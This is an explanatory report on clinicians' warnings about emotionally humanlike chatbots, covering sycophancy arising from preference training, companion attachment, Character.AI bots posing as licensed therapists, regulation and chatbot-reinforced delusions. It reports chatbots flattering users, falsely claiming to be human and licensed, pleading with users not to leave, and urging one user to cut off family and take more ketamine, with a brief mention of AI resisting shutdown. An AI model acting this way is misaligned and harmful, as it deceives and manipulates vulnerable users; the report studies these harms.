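# Psychologists' and psychiatrists' warnings about emotionally humanlike chatbots

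## Who is warning, and about which features of chatbots

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Current ones, such as ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing to predict how a text will continue. Since late 2024, psychologists, psychiatrists and some of their professional bodies have warned that chatbots that act like caring people can harm some users. They describe three harms. Users may mistake the chatbot for a qualified therapist or a real friend. The chatbot may repeatedly confirm a user's false belief. Some users may come to depend on the chatbot and withdraw from other people.

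The American Psychological Association (APA), the most prominent institution among the critics, has taken its concerns to US regulators and issued public advisories. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, argues in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that some features of chatbots are "antithetical to what a clinician would do". The two he singles out are that they rarely push back and that they sound so human that people find them trustworthy. Mitch Prinstein, the APA's senior science adviser, says a chatbot that mirrors how a person speaks creates "false intimacy".

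Headlines about "the APA" can mislead because the American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association share those initials. The "APA members" in the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) are psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, and they disagree about AI. In the association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), which gives results from more than 2,000 members, 40% rated AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional treatment, 38% expected AI to make professionals more effective, and 23% were unsure how the risks and benefits compare. Those questions were about AI in treatment, so the answers don't show what members think of AI companions (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant).

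Individual clinicians are often blunter than their associations. Allen Frances, who chaired the task force behind the fourth edition of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, told Webb (2026), in *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, that chatbots "can convincingly fake empathy, but they can't really feel it". Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, objects to all products that pretend to be people. Researchers, lawyers and parents have also given warnings. In October 2026 many of them met in North Carolina for what Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, described as the first annual conference on AI and human psychology. The AI Psychological Research Coalition announced a common programme in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and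 Policy Agenda* (2026).

### What makes a chatbot seem like someone

Six features recur in the warnings: a named persona, first-person talk of feelings, an expressive voice, memory of the user, constant availability, and agreement with the user. Developers produce these features in different ways, so they could remove one and keep the rest.

Developers create a chatbot's persona mostly by writing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These give it a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. To make a chatbot more humanlike for an experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) named it Alex, gave it a human emoji instead of a robot one, and had it use slang and vary the speed and length of its replies.

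Talk of feelings is even easier to produce, because the writing that models learn from is full of people saying that they are lonely or in love. Later training and instructions determine whether a model talks this way. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed their chatbot never to claim a body or emotions, but some companion products do express feelings. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions whose messages spoke of needing them, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Users came to feel responsible for the companion's emotional well-being and under pressure to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) offers an explanation from attachment theory, the psychology of how people seek safety in those close to them. It suggests that companions, unlike most other objects of attachment, engage both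 the urge to be comforted and the urge to look after someone.

An expressive voice comes from models trained on recorded speech, which reproduce its pauses and changes of tone. Memory is ordinary software that stores facts or excerpts from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input, so the chatbot can ask, for example, how the user's job interview went.

Constant availability is the feature that users most obviously want. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, told Scientific American that her young patients like being able to ask a question in the middle of the night. But constant availability also removes a check that human company provides. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question 20 times a day. Each answer is sensibly reassuring,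 but a friend would soon notice that she kept asking.

### How training rewards agreement

The clinicians' term for the sixth feature is sycophancy: a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in the making of a chatbot. In the usual version, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model that gives each reply a score *r*, chosen so that

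P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the choices people made. Finally they adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring replies. Nothing in the formula separates a reply that the rater liked for being right from one that the rater liked for being flattering. The rating also covers a single reply. A man who hears that his business plan is brilliant is pleased tonight, and nobody collects a rating when the business fails a year later.

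*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, explains that an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw the update within days. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

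Ratings probably reward warmth in the same way, since people say they want it. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot after a short chat with a fairly restrained one.

Frances told Webb that companies have made user engagement their highest programming priority, and Psychiatric Times (2025) published the same charge. OpenAI's account supports a weaker claim. OpenAI lists whether users like a response as one of several reward signals, along with correctness and safety, and it checks "usage patterns", among other things, before a launch. Training can drift towards flattery even if a company does not set out to hook anyone.

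### From human cues to harm

People have attributed minds to chatbots since the first ones were built. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, without understanding any of them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output looks like understanding is now called "the ELIZA effect".

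The effect can wear off. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, remembers ELIZA as impressive at first and then "a clever parlor trick". He recently tried a therapy bot with an animated face, and the effect wore off again when its voice fell out of sync with its lips and it replied to one of his answers with only "Gosh", then silence. Users of modern text chatbots encounter far fewer such lapses.

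Most of the warnings extend the ELIZA effect into a chain:

1. Human cues lead the user to treat the chatbot as if it had a mind.
2. The user then trusts it more and tells it more.
3. Trust and disclosure lead to one of three bad ends: reliance on advice that does not deserve it, false beliefs that grow firmer, or an attachment that crowds out other people.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, give the fullest clinical account of how chatbots may contribute to delusions. People often start using a chatbot for work or homework, find it helpful, and begin to talk about personal matters. Because they have little fear of judgement, they share odd ideas that they might never tell a friend. The chatbot's human cues encourage them to relate to it as if it were sentient, and it then sycophantically affirms whatever they have said. The psychiatrists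 call this mechanism provisional and allow that the causation may run the other way, with an illness that has already begun driving the heavy use. De Freitas and Cohen (2025), in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, propose that such apps can also foster dependence similar to that in human relationships.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran the largest test of the early links in the chain. In their first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o on everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was a machine, but 68% rated it humanlike, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious. When asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, people mentioned the flow of conversation, its grasp of their point of view and its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Users' attribution of a mind to a chatbot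 may therefore be weaker than the warnings suppose, and more a way of dealing with the chatbot than a belief about it.

The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the cues at random. The most human version scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale than the most mechanical one, and people sent it somewhat more messages. They did not trust it more, at least over a few minutes of typed small talk, and in a game with real stakes they gave both versions practically the same number of points. Brazilians responded well to the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reacted badly to one version of it. The researchers treat the differences between countries as exploratory because each version was tested with about 100 people per country. They did not study emotional crises, voice or months of use, where clinicians see the danger.

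A randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), tested the concern about attachment more directly. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning more or less inclined to display personality, feeling and personal interest in the user. People who used a chatbot steered towards this behaviour scored higher on every measure of attachment than those who used one steered away from it. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting. A review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concluded that research does not yet show that such bonds amount to attachment in the clinical sense.

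### Displayed emotion and real drives

Every step of this chain depends on what the user sees and hears. A companion's message that reads "please don't leave me" puts the same pressure on a lonely user whether or not the system feels anything. Sarma's research group takes the same approach in the screening questionnaire it is developing, where one item asks whether the patient believes that the chatbot has genuine feelings or its own consciousness. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that no single answer is necessarily a problem on its own.

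Some critics make claims about the machine's inner life. Turkle argues that a program without a body or a childhood has no standing to speak of fear or loss, and that it only performs "pretend empathy". If a future system did have feelings, she would have to withdraw the word "pretend". Her practical worry would still apply, because a child could still learn from an endlessly agreeable partner that friendship involves no friction.

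The clinicians' warnings also differ from a better-known fear about AI, that a system might acquire goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, and act on them against its makers' wishes. Such a system could be dangerous without using emotional language, so removing that language would not reduce the danger. A companion app can plead with a user to stay because its training rewarded pleading, with no drive behind the words, so proof that chatbots lack drives would not resolve the problem the clinicians describe.

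### What clinicians want done

The mildest proposals concern honesty. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* gives recommendations from the legal scholar Mindy Nunez Duffourc, the psychiatrist Falk Gerrik Verhees and the regulatory scientist Stephen Gilbert. They want chatbots to state that they are not approved mental health tools, stop impersonating therapists, and direct people to professional help when they need it. They also recommend robust age verification and a mandatory risk assessment before a product reaches the market (TU Dresden, 2025).

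Olisaeloka and colleagues ask developers to test models for sycophancy before release, and to detect very heavy use and interrupt it with prompts to take a break or go to sleep. They also want clinicians to routinely ask patients about chatbots.

The clinical neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion went further in a *Nature* commentary in 2025, which called for mandatory safeguards on emotionally responsive AI. He made four proposals:

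- A chatbot should keep reminding users that it is not human.
- It should flag language that suggests serious distress and point the user towards help.
- It should keep to conversational limits, which rule out simulated romantic intimacy and talk of suicide or death.
- Developers should bring in clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human-AI interaction to audit these systems.

The second proposal is harder to carry out than it sounds because people in a suicidal crisis do not always say so. John Torous, who directs a digital psychiatry division at a Harvard teaching hospital, told Hepburn in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that chatbots usually do send away users who announce such a crisis. The third proposal also has a drawback, since someone who can bring himself to mention suicide only to a machine would be unable to discuss it.

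Turkle proposes the strictest limits. She would keep what she calls "relational AI" away from children altogether and have companies stop making products that pretend to be people, including by having chatbots say "I". She doubts that disclaimers work, because the rest of the experience contradicts them. The ten-country study partly supports her. Its participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it could not claim to have feelings, but most still found it humanlike. However, seeming more human did not make them trust it more, so people's judgement may remain intact even if a disclaimer doesn't stop a chatbot from seeming like a person.

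Psychiatrists as a group favour regulation but do not go as far as Turkle. In the American Psychiatric Association's survey, 86% supported evidence-based standards for mental health apps, 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots, and 77% supported clearance of therapy apps by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry also asks for disclosure and audits, though largely to stop automated systems from withholding care or overriding clinicians.

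### Clinicians who see a use for warmth

Few of these people want to exclude chatbots from mental health care entirely. Evans has said that psychologists don't oppose building on the technology, though he thinks nothing on the market is safe enough. Frances cites an estimate that a billion people need help and a million clinicians are available to provide it. He expects hybrid treatment to become normal, with therapist and patient together writing the instructions for a chatbot that assists between sessions. He would bar people with severe mental illness, chronic isolation or addictive tendencies from using chatbots as therapists until the products are much safer.

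The psychologist Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy-chatbot company Woebot Health and so has a stake in the matter, makes the most direct case for warm chatbots. Writing in the same American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection as Turkle, she points out that researchers judge therapy bots partly by users' bond with them. On a standard questionnaire, users rate their agreement that the chatbot "cares about me even when I do things they may not approve of". In a purpose-built tool, she argues, that feeling serves the treatment, because someone who feels respected will attempt the hard exercises that bring about change. In a companion app, the relationship is the product, and the company earns more the longer it lasts.

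Turkle would see a high score on that questionnaire as a symptom of the problem, while Darcy takes it as a sign that treatment can begin. Banning every display of care would remove what Darcy thinks is useful along with what Turkle thinks is harmful. Darcy would prefer each chatbot to keep to one role that its user understands, just as a doctor may not also be a patient's lover.

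## Chatbots that present themselves as therapists or friends

The easiest of the clinicians' complaints to take to a regulator is that a chatbot claims to hold a psychologist's licence, because that claim is either true or false. In December 2024 Arthur Evans wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, and asked it to investigate companies whose chatbots pose as professionals. He named Character.AI, an app where people write fictional characters and chat with those written by others. Harrison Dupré, in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, quotes Evans's complaint that chatbots misrepresent themselves "as not only being human but being qualified, licensed professionals".

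An FTC spokesperson told Mashable that at least one commissioner had received the letter, according to a repost of Mashable's report, Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Evans then made the case to an FTC panel in February 2025. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) appeared the same month. By September the APA had also urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate, according to House subcommittee testimony by its health-care innovation director, Vaile Wright (American Psychological Association, 2025). A footnote in that testimony dates the APA's notice about its FTC request to July 2024, which can't be the letter's date because the letter was prompted partly by a lawsuit filed that December.

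Megan Garcia filed the earlier of the two lawsuits behind the letter, against Character.AI and Google, in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of using companion chatbots. One character he talked to falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, filed the Texas suit. He lashed out when they limited his screen time, and during that period he confided in a "psychologist" chatbot whose avatar was a sympathetic woman on an office couch. When he asked about the conflict, the bot replied that his childhood had been "robbed" from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get the time back. These details come from the families' side, as reported in a New York Times article reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

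Both cases are about more than credentials. Setzer had also formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a different character, so his mother's suit is at least as much about simulated intimacy. The APA's account of the Texas evidence is a little inconsistent. In the body of the testimony, Wright describes a "psychologist" character with more than 4.9 million chats, and then a remark by "a Character.ai chatbot" that seemed to excuse violence against parents. The summary at the front presents the two as a single bot.

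Evans also told the FTC panel that the bots encouraged users' beliefs even when those beliefs became dangerous, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose a licence or face civil or criminal liability. Clinicians learn both to support and to challenge patients, while a sycophantic chatbot only supports them. Renaming every "psychologist" on Character.AI would address the complaint about licences but not this one, because the characters would still agree with users.

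The company replied that every chat carries a notice that characters "are not real people" and that users should treat the model's output as fiction. Characters with "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names carry a second notice against relying on them for professional advice. Mentions of suicide or self-harm bring up a helpline. The company added that more than 80% of users were adults and that people came to write stories and role-play. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both suits, answered that a notice can't break the illusion when the conversation contradicts it.

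### The legal test for deception

Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a representation, or leaves out something important.
2. This is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. This would apply, for example, if a character called "Psychologist" told a user that it held a licence while a disclaimer at the foot of the page labelled it fictional.

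When Harrison Dupré tried one of Character.AI's popular therapist bots, which had logged over a million chats, it replied that it was licensed, had a Harvard degree and was human. These claims were false, but it is harder to establish who made them. A user wrote the character and the model composed the sentence, so the company can argue that it never claimed anything itself. The FTC penalised DoNotPay in the same month as Evans's presentation for offering "the world's first robot lawyer", but DoNotPay had made that claim in its own name. The counterargument is that Character.AI's own model produced the bot's words and its own site delivered them. Even ACT, a trade group for app developers, accepts that the FTC may act when companies lie about what an AI product can do.

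Whether the bot would mislead a reasonable person depends mostly on the disclaimer. The FTC judges the overall impression, and according to its 1983 statement, fine print may fail to correct a misleading claim. Here the bot flatly contradicts the disclaimer in conversation. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so a teenager's understanding could count. Character.AI's best defence is that an adult who sets up a role-play with a fictional psychologist isn't misled when the bot stays in character.

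Materiality is the easiest condition to meet, because a licence gives people a reason to follow someone's advice, and the FTC presumes that express claims and health claims matter to consumers. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) made the deception argument in a June 2025 complaint to the FTC and the states, calling the warnings on such bots "woefully inconsistent, short-lived, and insufficient".

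The licence claim therefore looks like a strong case if the FTC can attribute the bot's words to the company. A bot that calls itself a friend is much harder to challenge this way, because the claim can't be checked against a register and the user may know that the friend is software, as everyone in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did. In one example from Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, a companion bot tells a teenager to come back in half an hour because its parents are calling it to dinner. This example falls in between, since the bot makes a false statement of fact that a lonely 13-year-old might well act on.

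### False friends and adolescents

The APA addressed simulated friendship in an advisory on AI and adolescents released on 3 June 2025, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). The advisory covers ages 10 to 25. The APA argues that young people may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the advisory's conclusion that this difficulty probably makes them more trusting of AI-generated characters and more easily influenced by them, especially when the characters are presented as friends or mentors. The APA also fears that time with a chatbot will displace the relationships in which teenagers learn to deal with people.

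Kaminske writes in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* that the APA wants developers to remind young users regularly that they are talking to a bot and to steer them towards human contact. The APA also wants developers to set protective defaults, use less persuasive design and test their systems rigorously. It cautions against one rule for everybody, since a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old may need different advice.

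Mitch Prinstein told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 that the brain regions that respond to attention and praise mature rapidly at puberty, while the regions that restrain impulses don't finish developing until the mid-20s. A chatbot that constantly praises its users therefore appeals too strongly to adolescents. He described a cycle in which a teenager with weak social skills retreats to a chatbot, gets no practice with people, meets rejection and retreats again. In his view, minor conflict is part of that practice because it teaches compromise and empathy, and chatbots offer almost no conflict.

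His footnotes show how much of this comes from research on chatbots.

| Claim in the testimony | What Prinstein cites | Is it chatbot evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots flatter and agree | A 2025 preprint on sycophancy in language models | Yes, about the models' replies rather than their effect on teenagers |
| Adolescents who use AI for companionship are lonelier | An unpublished manuscript, titled as a study of young adults | Yes, but a snapshot, which can't show which came first |
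| Young children credit machines with feelings and take moral cues from them | Experiments with social robots and a talking doll | Nearly; the machines date from before modern chatbots |
| The adolescent brain craves social reward | A study of social media "likes" and work on brain development | No |
| Friendships in youth shape adult health and work | Decades of research on peer relations | No |
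| Children trust AI more than parents and teachers | A study of social media use and advice for early-childhood educators | Not to judge by their titles |

The claim in the last row is the weakest, and Prinstein put it in bold type. His argument about the brain is better founded but incomplete. "Likes" come from other teenagers, whose approval adolescents want, and he cites no study of whether praise from software appeals to them as much. He acknowledged that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data, and that he had not yet seen figures on how many adolescents used chatbots as therapists. He thought Congress should act anyway, because waiting for long-term studies would repeat the mistake it made with social media.

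Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from GAO, Congress's audit office.

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) widened its advice to users of all ages. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises against using chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, but says they may supplement treatment. The APA asks lawmakers to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also asks developers to reduce the features that make chatbots seem human and to limit their memory, so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. Honest labeling would satisfy the December 2024 complaint, but the limits on memory and humanlike features would change the product even for users who know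 it isn't a person.

### Can a chatbot help?

Chatbots do sometimes help, and the APA agrees. *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the APA's April 2026 survey of psychologists, in which 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Among psychologists whose patients already used chatbots socially or as a mental health aid, 41% said patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% reported patients becoming dependent. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

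Experiments can give firmer evidence, depending on what they measure. Gabe Hatch, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, had human clinicians and ChatGPT respond to descriptions of fictional couples in therapy. The 830 people who judged the answers rated ChatGPT's higher overall and as more empathic. But nobody in the study received treatment, and people can like a reply that doesn't help them.

The best-known trial of a chatbot as actual treatment tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy and trained on dialogues written with experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. They reported effect sizes, the difference between the groups' average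 improvements divided by the typical spread in people's scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At four and eight weeks, Therabot's effect sizes were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety, and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and eating.

Those effects are large, but a waiting list is easy to outperform. People on it know they are getting no treatment, while the others get attention and a reason to expect improvement. It would be more useful for a university counselling service to know how a chatbot compares with the treatment it already offers. A trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2026 allows that kind of comparison because it divided 995 students among an AI, group therapy and a waiting list.

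Therabot's result can't be applied to companion apps, mainly because of differences in supervision, users and purpose rather than the quality of the language model. Clinicians helped write Therabot's training data, and staff monitored its conversations and could step in. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, whereas companion apps accept anyone who signs up. Therabot was also built for a task with an end, whereas the maker of a companion app, as Alison Darcy pointed out, earns more the longer the relationship lasts. The APA's November advisory makes the same distinction. It says that the studies that found benefits didn't include general-purpose chatbots, and that even purpose-built tools lack large, high-quality trials.

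Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist, and they improved. This complicates the APA's warning about a "false sense" of therapeutic alliance with chatbots. The APA may be right about what a chatbot is capable of, but a one-sided bond evidently doesn't prevent people from benefiting.

Chatbots built for health can also be unsafe. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss tips. As of November 2026, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot for mental health care, according to the Government Accountability Office, although two companies advertise that their products have a designation for faster review.

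### What regulators and Character.AI did

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, ordering seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to young users. PYMNTS's *FTC Probes AI Chatbots’ Impact on Child Safety* lists the companies as Google, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, says the inquiry concerns harm to children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, begins with the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The FTC's concern therefore extended well beyond characters with invented licences.

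The FTC used its section 6(b) power to demand information for a study. Such a demand is not an accusation that a company broke the law. These studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) belong to a separate investigation.

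State legislatures moved faster:

- Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 against using AI as a substitute for licensed therapy, as the training vendor AI CERTs notes.
- California's AB 489 bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, which is very nearly what Evans had asked for.
- California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots and lets injured users sue. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that they needn't wait for a regulator to act.
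- New York requires companion apps to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and Connecticut has since passed a law of its own, SB 5.

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, expects a patchwork of state laws that is costly to comply with and protects few children. She would rely on parental controls and safeguards against documented harms rather than age verification and blanket bans, which she regards as failed ideas borrowed from social media policy. Wright, by contrast, wants robust age checks.

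Four senators also pressed Meta in a letter in June 2025, after 404 Media found that therapist bots made with Meta's tools gave out licence numbers and credentials. That December, 42 state attorneys general demanded that 13 AI companies fix "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025).

In October 2025 Character.AI went beyond disclaimers and announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused her son's death.

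Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The assets for sale included what users had confided in their chats. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of the chats (TechSpot, 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI promised that the service would keep running and that adults' data would transfer with it, but that the accounts and data of under-18s would not (Character.AI, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

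## How conversations with a chatbot can reinforce delusions

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of touch with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Østergaard had no patients to report, so he made up examples, such as a person convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought the danger came partly from the conflict between knowing that a chatbot is a machine and feeling that it is alive. In a follow-up in August 2025, he also drew on newer research into sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter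 and agree with users. By then, users and relatives had written to him about episodes much like the ones he had imagined.

Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that his personal opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. One reason for doubt is that delusions have always drawn on the technology of the day. Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson write in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that patients in earlier decades believed they received secret messages from the radio and then from television. They see chatbots as continuing this pattern, though they grant that a fluent, responsive system can seem more personal. Unlike a newsreader on television, a chatbot will reply when someone asks it whether a delusion is true.

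### The proposed loop

Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant with no history of mental illness, used ChatGPT for office work before he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation. The chatbot affirmed the idea and told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false worlds to wake others. Within weeks he was convinced, and he spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it. He followed its advice to cut ties with his family, who might have talked him out of the belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice. Ketamine alone can distort a person's sense of reality.

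His story contains every step of the loop that researchers propose, in which a user voices an odd idea, the chatbot affirms and elaborates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the user stops hearing other people's doubts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) places withdrawal from other people late in the process, when the chatbot has become the user's only confidant. But withdrawal is also a common early sign of psychosis. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while his parents noticed growing secrecy. He was already withdrawn and receiving "coded messages" when he was referred for treatment, so he may have turned to the chatbot because he was ill.

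Chat logs give some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other's endorsement of delusions. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had had delusional episodes. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages could affect what the user wrote later fitted the data far better than one in which they couldn't. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer.

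The chatbot's own earlier replies had the largest influence on it over time. They are part of the text it continues, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that a given reply would endorse a delusion. Making a chatbot less flattering may therefore not be enough unless it also learns to take back what it has said.

All 19 people had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so they don't represent users in general. The method also shows only that chatbot messages help predict later user messages. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could have made a user's messages more delusional regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

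### How agreement misleads an ideal reasoner

Chandra and colleagues asked whether the loop requires a vulnerable user. They simulated a user who reasons perfectly, using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. She starts undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she voices an opinion, tending towards the one she currently thinks is more likely. The chatbot has two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines, and mentions one of them. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger.

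The user assumes that the chatbot picks its fact at random. One fact that points towards danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

and moves her from 50% to 60% confidence. Once she has heard twelve more facts for danger than for safety, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something false. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

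An impartial chatbot almost never takes her that far, because most of the facts are evidence of safety. A sycophantic one picks, or invents, whichever fact best supports what she has just said. If she hears a few alarming facts early, she expresses fear more often, and each time the chatbot gives her another reason for it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that flattered in one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, and a chatbot that always flattered misled half of the users.

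Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to report. At least one of the two headlines points towards danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices the fear hears support for it in 64% of rounds instead of 40%, and she mistakes this for a fair sample. Warning her that the chatbot might flatter her also helps only partly. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both kept spiralling even after they came to suspect flattery.

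The simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement alone can reinforce a false belief, but not how often this happens. The simulated user has no friends and no source of news except the chatbot. Her "delusion" is only high confidence in a false claim, and unlike a patient with a real delusion, she would drop it if she saw enough good evidence.

### What humanlike cues add

Nothing in that simulation has a name, a voice or feelings, so a chatbot as impersonal as a search engine could in principle do the same harm. Humanlike cues may have more influence on what the delusion is about. Many of the people in Mehta and colleagues' sample believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. To someone with that belief, an expression of feeling from the chatbot would look like evidence, and the chatbot's agreement would then strengthen the belief.

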